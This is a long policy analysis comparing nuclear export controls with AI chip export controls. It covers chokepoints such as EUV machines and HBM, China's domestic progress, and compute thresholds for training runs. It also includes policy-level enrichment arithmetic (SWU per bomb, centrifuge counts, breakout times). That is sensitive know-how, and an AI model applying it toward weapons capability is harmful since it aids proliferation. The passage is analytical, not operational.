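The nuclear and chip supply chains narrow in different places. In the nuclear chain, the hardest thing to obtain is the fissile material, near the end. The step before it is a centrifuge plant, which is easier for a country to hide than for others to forbid. Before that come steels, fibres and frequency converters, which many companies sell. Suppliers have less control at each step back from the bomb. In the chip chain, the finished chip is the easiest item to obtain because sellers ship millions of them. One company makes the machine that prints the chips, and another makes the machine's optics. Control gets stronger with each step back, at least as far as the optics.

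The US government and its allies can therefore choose where in the supply chain to impose controls. The options differ mainly in how quickly they affect a buyer and how goods get past the controls.

| What governments withhold | When the buyer feels it | Main leak |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Within months | Resale and smuggling |
| Memory and fabrication | When stocks run out | Stockpiling and front companies |
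| Chipmaking machines | Over several years | Lawful sales of slightly older machines |
| Parts of those machines | When a machine fails or a rival tries to build one | Ordinary parts with many makers |

A ban on finished chips works fastest, because a company that cannot buy them has less computing power that same year. It is also the hardest to enforce, because millions of chips are in circulation and any reseller can hold a few thousand. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, even counting China's own production. That gap is consistent with effective controls, but American companies have also spent far more on data centres, and these figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

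Controls on memory and fabrication are meant to limit a country's ability to make its own chips, rather than its access to finished ones. The buyers of these goods are chipmakers, which are fewer and easier to identify than the buyers of servers. But buyers who expect a control can stockpile components beforehand, so it may have little effect for a year or more. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, the month the United States announced its restrictions. At the H100's five or six stacks per chip, that would be enough for more than a million accelerators.

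Chipmaking machines are the least prone to smuggling. ASML sold 327 lithography systems of all types in 2025 and reported 153 new ones in the first half of 2026 (ASML, 2026), few enough for a customs service to track each one. Nobody can move a 180-tonne EUV machine discreetly, and it would be very hard to install or keep running without ASML's engineers.

Export rules have kept EUV machines out of China, but many DUV machines have remained legal to sell there, and customers in China provided 36.1 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2024 and 29.1 per cent in 2025. Many of those machines print ordinary chips, but some could help to print advanced ones through multiple patterning. About 95 per cent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so a new ban limits how much chipmaking capacity a country can add but doesn't take away what it already has.

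Governments can still limit those machines after delivery by refusing spare parts. A lithography system needs servicing, so without parts it would gradually produce less. The same refusal can hold back a rival toolmaker that has designed its own machine but still imports its optics or lasers. This works well for the few parts that only one company can make, but badly for the rest. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and the pumps, valves, cables and bearings in a lithography machine are similar to the goods that Iran's buyers found in Europe. A government that tries to control everything in an EUV machine will have to monitor a large number of ordinary sales by companies that may not know how their products will be used, which is also the hardest task in nuclear supply controls.

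These measures also depend on one another. Banning only chips gives the target a good reason to build its own factories and leaves it free to buy the machines for them, while a target denied only the machines can still buy finished chips. This was less of a problem for nuclear suppliers because they never sold finished weapons.

### Which step the lesson selects

The lesson applies to chips, and in one respect it fits them better than uranium. Nuclear suppliers knew which step was hardest but could not keep the machinery for it scarce. EUV lithography machines are hard to reproduce, and only one company makes them, using optics from a single supplier, Zeiss. Both companies are in countries that cooperate with the United States. If a government could control only one item in the chip supply chain for the next ten years, it should probably be the EUV machine, along with its optics.

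That answer depends on the ten-year timeframe. Losing chips or HBM will affect a company short of computing power in 2027 long before losing a machine that would have taken years to install and bring up to full production. HBM is the best candidate for a control that works faster, since every leading accelerator needs it and only three companies make it. But those companies are spread across two countries and all know how to make it, so a fourth maker seems more likely than a rival to ASML.

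The choice also assumes that leading AI chips will continue to need the finest patterns. Diffusion plants stayed scarce, but that stopped mattering once centrifuges could enrich uranium instead. Similarly, a government doesn't have to build an EUV machine if it can get enough computing power, at a price it will pay, by using DUV machines with more exposures or by wiring together larger numbers of weaker chips. ASML lists alternative technologies and newcomers driven by "the ambition of self-sufficiency" among the threats to its business. A government that relies on the EUV chokepoint should watch for cheaper ways around it at least as closely as it watches for copies of the machine.

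## Can the target learn to make it?

The second nuclear lesson is that refusing to sell something delays a determined buyer but rarely stops it for good. The length of the delay depends on how soon the buyer can make the item or an adequate substitute. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and one of Wood's co-authors, argued in 2014 that this delay had already ended for the gas centrifuge.

### Kemp's case against relying on supply controls

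Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without any material that export controls could catch. This centrifuge performs far worse than the machines commercial firms run today. According to a passage from the article reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would have fitted in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

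The evidence is mostly historical. Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his main finding, that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Citing the same article, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives a slightly different count in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, writing that 13 of the 20 states with enrichment plants had built them without outside help. Kemp thinks technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering became good enough to make centrifuges.

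American officials had worried about this much earlier. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an official estimate that even non-industrial countries such as Cuba or Egypt could have centrifuges in about eight years, but only with help from a more advanced country. Kemp's conclusion is bleaker because it doesn't treat such help as necessary.

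The controls still keep high-performance centrifuges from spreading and hinder governments that manage research badly, so Kemp doesn't propose abolishing them. But Kemp would put more effort into addressing the reasons states want a bomb. Most of the countries in the study, including Italy and Sweden, learned to enrich uranium but never built a weapon, so we can't infer much from the 14 successes about how many states would have armed themselves.

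### Tacit knowledge, bad management and delay

*The threat of nuclear proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) shows that the early nuclear weapons projects all succeeded, while later ones took longer and often failed, even though the technology was older and better known. If technical difficulty had decided the outcomes, the earliest projects should have been the slowest and failed most often, so Hymans concludes that something else explains the outcomes. This pattern doesn't show how much supply controls mattered, since the later projects were also the ones that faced them.

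Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that drawings and components can cross a border, but tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't write down, mostly stays behind. Khan took plans for a centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not record why the designers had chosen a certain material or tolerance.

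Pakistan had planned to build a simpler centrifuge, with a single short rotor that spins below the speed at which it starts to flex. It dropped that plan for Khan's design, which joined several rotors with flexible bellows. Kemp estimates that Pakistan needed six years to complete its design, whereas countries that developed the simple type themselves took two on average. Libya and Iran then bought Khan's design and had the same problems. Iran recognised that the design was poor, but did not test a centrifuge with a new design until 2009.

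Montgomery also blames poor governance, such as the rivalry between Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programmes. All three countries were slow to manufacture parts at home, so they depended on foreign suppliers that export controls could restrict.

Kemp and Montgomery disagree less than they seem to, since both think a competent state would have done better to build a crude centrifuge than to buy a sophisticated one. Denying imports delayed the states that needed them, which were often the states least able to use them. A government with good engineers and modest ambitions could largely ignore the controls. For chips, the comparison therefore depends on whether China has the engineers and whether a crude product would be good enough.

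### China's own lithography machines

China is far better placed than Libya was. It has a huge electronics industry and plenty of state money. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* describes Chinese machines for etching, cleaning and depositing material on wafers as world-class, but China lags in lithography.

In July 2026, news emerged that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had started producing immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Planned output is about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna delivered the first five that month for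 testing in chip factories. James compares those five with ASML's 130 a year.

The Straits Times' source said the Chinese machine's quality was still far below that of ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that a factory needs a machine that works quickly, lines up each layer precisely with the last, and keeps doing so over thousands of wafers. A UBS analyst judged China's lithography to be roughly where ASML's was in 2004.

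According to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), another Chinese toolmaker, SMEE, says that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its chip-printing machines are now domestic. If that is right, refusing to sell parts will hold SMEE back less, although the components it still imports could include the hardest to make.

Forecasters may have underestimated this programme. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the news a month later as an embarrassment for the group. Five machines under test are not commercial scale, so the forecast could still be right. But 20 working machines in 2027 would be about 15 per cent of ASML's annual output, which would be hard to reconcile with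 commercial scale being another eight years away.

EUV is much further off. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype of an EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that 90 per cent of it is said to be Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away. ASML was using a 250-watt source for volume production in 2018 and demonstrated a 1,000-watt one in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). The comparison is rough because Langdao doesn't say where along the light's path it measured the 15 watts. Langdao would also still need the mirrors and the other parts of a complete machine.

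Jo reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) that experts doubt China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, had yet to hear of anyone using in mass production a DUV machine that China had announced some years earlier. The experts also note that announcing a prototype can attract funding and put pressure on Washington to lift its restrictions. A prototype in an exhibition hall is therefore weak evidence, and machines running in a chip factory, like the ones Aishengna is now testing, would be much better.

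### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year. It also forecast that Huawei's chips would stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

The 4 per cent figure reflects gaps in both the number of chips and their performance. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million, and each Nvidia chip does several times as much work. In H100-equivalents, Huawei will make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. The lag in years is the time between the two companies' releases of chips with similar performance. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The first Huawei chip likely to come close to Nvidia's B200, from late 2024, is due in late 2028.

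Epoch AI built the estimate from memory, because high-bandwidth memory is what Huawei lacks most. The roughly 13 million foreign HBM stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled before the US ban should run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. The researchers worked out which of Huawei's chips could use each source of memory and how many it would support:

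| Source of memory | Huawei chip | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

Half of the chips use no HBM. Huawei intends these for the stage of inference in which a model processes its prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data. Generating the answer needs faster memory, so Huawei saves its HBM for chips that do that.

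Epoch AI estimated how much Huawei could produce in 2027 and 2028 using only Chinese HBM. By 2028, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI started from outside estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, which rise from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. It assumed that Huawei would get 65 to 75 per cent of the resulting HBM, added a smaller supplier's output, and allowed for defects and a five-month production time. It then converted the memory into chips and the chips into H100-equivalents. It estimated Nvidia's output in a similar way, starting from Nvidia's share of the world's HBM.

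The gap can be split into two factors:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's advantage would be about 200-fold in 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100-fold in 2028 (11 × 9). The actual gap in 2026 is nearer 25-fold, because Huawei still has other memory to use. The first factor is the gap in memory, most of which China's memory makers are expected to close in those two years, as Kemp would have predicted. The second is Nvidia's advantage in what it gets out of each gigabyte, which more than triples.

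### What would break the forecast

Faster progress in memory is the obvious risk. Epoch AI tested an optimistic case in which China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia should make in 2028. Smuggling would help less. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

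The result also depends on the measure used. Some AI work is limited by how fast a chip moves data rather than how fast it calculates. Measured by total memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's instead of 1 per cent. New algorithms that needed less bandwidth would let Huawei use more ordinary memory, though they would help Nvidia too. The forecast covers only one Chinese company, but Huawei appears to account for about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI computing output, so adding the others would not change the result much.

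A bigger surprise could come from manufacturing. The forecast assumes that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot print chips denser than 5-nanometre class this decade because it has no EUV machines. Huawei's answer is to stack two layers of processor, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area.

Stacking is much easier with small chips. Suppose that 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. At the same density of defects, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre AI processors would work. If a manufacturer stacked each type in untested pairs, about half of the phone stacks would have two working layers, but fewer than 2 per cent of the AI stacks would. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and plans its first folded AI chip for 2030. Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser chips in 2028.

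None of these changes would close the gap by itself before 2030. The gap is so wide that the forecast's main conclusion would hold even if the forecast were off by a factor of three. But the forecast relies heavily on company roadmaps, and either Nvidia or Huawei could fall behind schedule.

### Fixed targets and moving ones

Kemp thought it unsurprising that so many states could build centrifuges, because "the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static" while states' abilities grew. A bomb still needs about the same amount of fissile material, and slow centrifuges can still produce it, so every year of learning brought a programme closer to a fixed goal.

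A country trying to match the best AI chips has no fixed goal, because the best chips keep improving. If the best chip doubles in performance every two years and a follower stays four years behind, the follower's chips also double every two years but always have a quarter of the leader's performance. If the leader stopped improving, the follower would catch up in four years. The real gap is growing. Going by specifications, Nvidia's best chip has about 7 times the arithmetic performance of Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects this ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027.

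But chips can also serve fixed goals, such as training a model on the scale of GPT-4. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s, equivalent to about 8,000 H100s. Huawei's output for 2026 amounts to more than 100 times as much computing power, though its software would make that power hard to use. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. Still, China now makes enough hardware to match the best models of 2023, and the controls could at most have delayed that.

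Kemp's argument therefore applies to chips when export controls are meant to prevent something that takes a fixed amount of computing power, such as training a model with a particular dangerous ability. The argument is much weaker if the controls are meant to keep China behind the United States, because the level China has to reach keeps rising. But it rises only because Nvidia, its suppliers and their customers keep spending enormous sums to raise it. If that spending fell sharply, Huawei would start to catch up, whatever the export rules said.

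### Does denial speed up self-reliance?

A supplier that refuses to sell gives its customer a reason to become a competitor, as the United States learned with enriched uranium. In the 1960s it supplied nearly all the enrichment that non-communist countries bought, using plants built for its weapons programme, and its low prices gave customers little reason to build their own. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new orders because it had committed all its capacity.

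The closure made it easier for European governments to justify the cost of their own enrichment projects, but they already wanted independence and had started them before the closure. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the treaty behind Urenco in 1970, and France set up the French-led Eurodif consortium in 1973. After the closure, Urenco expanded and Eurodif built a large plant that opened in 1979. Brazil, which had been counting on American fuel, agreed in 1975 to buy enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany.

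Supporters of chip sales make a similar case about China. They argue that a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to buy from Huawei, and its programmers keep writing for Nvidia's software. Epoch AI describes how refusing to sell could help Huawei instead. Chip software improves when demanding customers find its faults, and export controls push China's best AI developers towards Huawei, which can learn from the faults they find. Lithography may work the same way. Liu (2026), in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, reports that China's machines do not endanger ASML's dominance "unless the US steps in". A Chinese chipmaker has little reason to rely on an untested machine while it can still buy from ASML, and a wider ban would take away that option.

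Some of the timing fits. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, ten months after the first US chip rules. Huawei, which lost access to foreign chip factories, now organises much of the domestic effort, backing lithography suppliers and connecting them with chipmakers, according to *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026).

But China was trying to develop its own chips before the controls began. SMEE was founded in 2002. The government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018. Selling chips to China also doesn't reliably make it dependent, since Beijing was able to turn away many of the H200s that Washington offered in 2026.

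A target may also be motivated to make a controlled good but unable to do so. Huawei has had a strong reason to find Chinese HBM since the end of 2024, but two years later fewer than one in six of its AI chips use it. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made Huawei's progress harder, slower and more expensive, even as they bring it customers. On current evidence, losing the inputs has hurt Huawei more than the extra demand has helped it, at least in the short run.

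The balance probably differs by product. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei a protected market and takes away nothing it needs for manufacturing. A ban on HBM or EUV machines also encourages Chinese substitutes, but it deprives Huawei of things it can't yet replace. A government worried about Chinese self-reliance has a better case for selling chips than for selling the equipment to make them. The United States took roughly this approach to nuclear fuel, selling enriched uranium but not enrichment plants.

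That policy depended on customers trusting the supplier, and the events of 1974 damaged that trust. Washington has rewritten its chip rules repeatedly since 2022, sometimes within months of a sale becoming legal. A Chinese company planning its data centres for the next five years would be unwise to assume that American chips will still be available, so an offer to resume sales is unlikely to restore much of the old dependence.

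## How many centrifuges or chips make a strategic difference

A few centrifuges cannot enrich enough uranium for a bomb in any useful time, and a few chips cannot train a leading AI model, so officials need to know how many would make a strategic difference before they can decide which sales to stop. For centrifuges, they can calculate this in a few lines from published figures. They can do a similar calculation for chips, but the result is much less useful as a limit.

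### One bomb's worth of enrichment

The IAEA's significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, including an allowance for material lost in processing, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

Enriching natural uranium to 93 per cent takes 202 SWU per kilogram, according to *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (Holdren, 2026), if the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. One bomb's worth therefore takes about:

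25 kg × 202 SWU per kg = 5,050 SWU

(The agency's 25 kilograms counts only the uranium-235. Including the other 7 per cent of the material raises the total to about 5,400.)

The number of centrifuges needed is the enrichment work required for a bomb divided by what one machine does in a year. Iran's first model averaged about 0.8 SWU a year, according to production data cited by Iran Watch, which tracks the country's weapons programmes. At that rate, enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year takes about 6,300 machines. Outside estimates of the early centrifuges' output were once higher. Arms Control Wonk (2006) calculated 2.3 SWU a year, which would lower the number to about 2,200. A modern commercial machine does around 50 SWU a year, so about 100 would be enough.

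These are small numbers by the standards of the civil industry. Holdren calculates that a large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, enough for 29 bombs. American reactors together use about 15 million SWU a year, or 3,000 times what one bomb takes.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need, once it decided to build a bomb, to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one:

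breakout time = SWU still needed ÷ SWU the plant delivers per year

How much more enrichment work a state needs to do to make weapons-grade uranium depends heavily on the uranium it already has, because most of the work comes at the start, when there is the most uranium-238 to remove. By Holdren's figures, 71 per cent of the work is done by the time uranium reaches the 5 per cent enrichment used in power stations, and 97 per cent by the time it reaches 60 per cent, the highest level Iran is known to have reached.

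Iran Watch estimated that a hypothetical secret plant with 3,132 of Iran's newer centrifuges would need 496 days to make enough material for five bombs from natural uranium, 153 days from uranium enriched to 5 per cent and 15 days from uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A plant half the size would take twice as long. Fifteen days is half the time the IAEA allows itself to detect a loss of highly enriched uranium. The state would still have to turn the material into a weapon, which would take between a month and a year according to estimates cited by Holdren.

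A limit on centrifuges is of little use without a limit on the stock of enriched uranium. Wood and colleagues recommended storing it away from the plant, in a chemical form that cannot be fed directly into a centrifuge. They thought this would help with small plants, but that large ones could quickly make enough material for a bomb even from natural uranium.

Experts also disagree about the 25 kilograms. Iran Watch assumes that a weapon needs 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, of which 16 kilograms end up in the finished core. It also reports that some experts think as little as seven kilograms could produce a smaller explosion. The right figure could therefore be a few times lower than the official one, though it would still change little over time.

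### The sum for a training run

For AI, the unit of work is the arithmetic operation, and the total for a training run is:

training computation = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips, so 40 per cent of the peak is a reasonable assumption. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds. For 100,000 H100s, the sum is:

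100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

That is about 15 times what GPT-4 took, but less than the largest runs have taken since. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Its highest estimate for any run is about 5 × 10^26, for Grok 4.

Figures for the newest models are guesses, because developers rarely publish them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic used around 10^27 operations for Claude Mythos, a leading model of 2026. That is roughly in line with the longer trend. The table gives the number of H100s that would complete each training run in 90 days.

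| Model | Training operations | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 1 × 10^24 | 320 |
| Qwen-2 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | 960 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6,800 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 148,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 161,000 |
| Claude Mythos (2026, a guess) | 10^27 | 320,000 |

A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers needs about half as many chips as one that uses 16-bit numbers, because an H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast. A calculation posted with *My picture of the present in AI* on the forum LessWrong suggests that frontier developers now usually train this way. In that calculation, 200,000 H100s perform 1.3 × 10^27 operations in three months.

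The world's largest AI data centre in September 2024 had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled about every seven months since. The largest is now Colossus 2, in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its computing power at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts it at 1.5 million by November. If the Colossus 2 data centre ran as efficiently as the calculation assumes, it could complete the 100,000-chip training run in six days and repeat GPT-4's in about ten hours.

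China also has data centres large enough for the 100,000-chip run. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026.

### What 760 H100s can do

The US rule of November 2026 on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies above a total of 12,000,000 TPP, as Morrison Foerster explain. TPP is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

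1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Using 16-bit numbers gives the same answer, since the speed halves as the bit length doubles.

In 90 days, 758 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, which is between the amounts used to train DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen-2, two Chinese models from 2024. They would need more than two years to repeat GPT-4's training and about a century to perform 10^27 operations. Colossus 2 is about 2,000 times larger than a cluster of 758 H100s, so the limit is a very strict barrier to frontier training.

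But in five months, a cluster at the limit of 758 H100s could perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is Scher and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek's R1. In less than six weeks, it could pass 10^24 operations, the point at which their proposed treaty would ban training.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The trained weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of 16 H100s. A data centre at the limit could therefore run nearly 50 copies, each serving many users at once.

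The limit is below what frontier training requires, but it still allows a company to run a good model. It works better as a way to exempt small customers from licensing than as an AI version of the significant quantity.

### A late bomb and a late model

Both calculations multiply the number of machines by the time they run, so a buyer with half the machines can get the same result in twice the time. The delay matters much more for AI, because a bomb finished two years late still works, while leading AI training runs keep growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run that took two years would finish when the leading runs were 25 times as large as when it started.

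Chips are also useful in quantities far too small for a frontier training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve its products and half for research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A thousand extra chips could serve more customers or test more ideas, freeing other chips for training.

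Chips have no threshold like a state's first bomb, and each additional chip tends to add less capability than the one before. A chip control can therefore tolerate more leakage than a nuclear one, and a rough comparison gives an idea of how much more. One bomb takes about 1/3,000 of the enrichment work that American reactors use in a year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, and the same fraction of that is about 6,700. A buyer who gathered all 6,700 in one place could repeat GPT-4's training in 90 days, but would have only about 2 per cent of the chips needed for a run of 10^27 operations in the same time.

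If the aim is to keep a rival behind, leakage can be measured in time:

years behind = log(leader's computing power ÷ rival's) ÷ log(yearly growth)

If computing power grows fivefold a year, a rival that can use only a tenth as much on its largest run is about 17 months behind. If smuggling doubled its supply, it could use a fifth as much and would be 12 months behind. Each doubling is worth about five months, whether the rival goes from 1,000 chips to 2,000 or from 100,000 to 200,000. A control that leaks this badly is less effective but still has some effect.

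The formula leaves out differences in software and skill. It also assumes that fivefold annual growth will continue, which is doubtful because the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. If leading runs slowed to that pace, a doubling of computing power would equal about nine months of growth, and the same amount of smuggling would matter more.

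### Where a threshold might still exist

The best candidate for a threshold is the smallest cluster that can train a frontier model in a reasonable time. A training run of 10^27 operations in 90 days needs about 160,000 H100s with 8-bit numbers, or 320,000 with 16-bit. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a similar minimum of 200,000 chips, and points out that chips are also needed for customers and experiments.

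A company also has to run many experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI probably used more computing power to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. The total computing power that leading companies use may therefore be a better guide than the size of one run. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading American developers each used between 615,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

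ChinaTalk estimates that all of China has about 2.8 million chips, including those its companies rent abroad, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8 million. If the central estimate is right, China has more than enough for one or two frontier developers, but many companies share the chips and use them for many purposes.

A limit on the country's total would therefore come too late to prevent a frontier run. Limiting how many chips any one company can gather might still work if training requires the chips to be close together. Barnett warns that better methods of distributed training, which splits a run among separate clusters, would weaken this limit.

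Another threshold could be based on what a model can do. Barnett is most concerned about systems that could automate AI research, since a developer could use one to build better successors without much more hardware. The first developer to advance that way might gain a sudden advantage, as the first state with a bomb did. But nobody knows how much computing power such a system would take, and any figure will be a guess until someone builds one. AI has no equivalent of the decades of weapon tests that nuclear officials can draw on.

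### Better algorithms lower the threshold every year

Even a correct threshold would soon be out of date, because developers keep finding better algorithms and training data that let them reach the same capability with less computing power. It is as if the uranium needed for a bomb fell from 25 kilograms this year to 2.5 kilograms next year and 250 grams the year after.

That example assumes that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, the central estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). The 80 per cent interval runs from twofold to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the requirement halved every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a different method and found rates higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent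 with them.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the research institute where Barnett works, gives the highest of the serious estimates. It measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is the rate that matters most for a country trying to catch up.

Suppose reaching some capability today takes 100,000 H100s running for 90 days. The table shows how long it would be before the 758 H100s allowed by the November 2026 rule could reach it in 90 days.

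| Fall in computing power needed, per year | Years until 758 H100s are enough |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of the 2026 interval) | 7.0 |
| 2.8-fold (2024 estimate) | 4.7 |
| 10-fold (2026 central estimate) | 2.1 |
| 50-fold (high end of the 2026 interval) | 1.2 |

A limit set in 2026 would last into the 2030s under one assumption but be useless by early 2028 under another, which is too wide a range for planning.

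The estimates are uncertain because researchers have few models to compare and often don't know how much computing power went into them. Many researchers also assume that every company has equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI's article acknowledges a criticism that this assumption could have made one of its author's earlier estimates up to nine times too high. Training models to score well on standard tests may also make progress look greater than it is.

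A small cluster may benefit less than this, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power in runs of 10^15 operations, but 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. Two such changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, could explain most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023.

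If so, part of the apparent gain from better algorithms comes from having more chips, and a company limited to 758 H100s would gain less from a published discovery than a company with a million. That would make chip controls more durable than the table suggests. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments were tiny and the conclusion extrapolates from them to runs about 100,000 times larger.

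Better data may help small developers more. Epoch AI argues that much of the recent progress comes from data, including text generated by other models. In an early example, developers trained a small model to imitate a larger one, BERT, and the small model kept 97 per cent of BERT's capability with 3 per cent of the computing power. A follower can use this method because the leader has already trained the large model.

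Chips still matter, because the leader can use the same discoveries on far more hardware. Better algorithms weaken fixed limits the most. To keep a particular capability out of reach, a government would have to lower its limit about tenfold every year, on the central estimate, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under the rules. If the trend continued, as Barnett points out, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and no export control could keep track of all such cards.

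## What happens as the controlled goods age

Better algorithms get more out of an old chip each year, but the chip becomes less important as newer ones come out. Nuclear goods barely change in usefulness or importance. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years and plutonium-239 one of about 24,000, so if enough of either for a bomb leaked in 1980, it is still enough today. Centrifuges wear out, but good ones can run for many years. A supplier's mistake therefore matters for much longer with nuclear goods, where it is close to permanent, than with chips, where it loses importance within a few years.

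### How fast chips age

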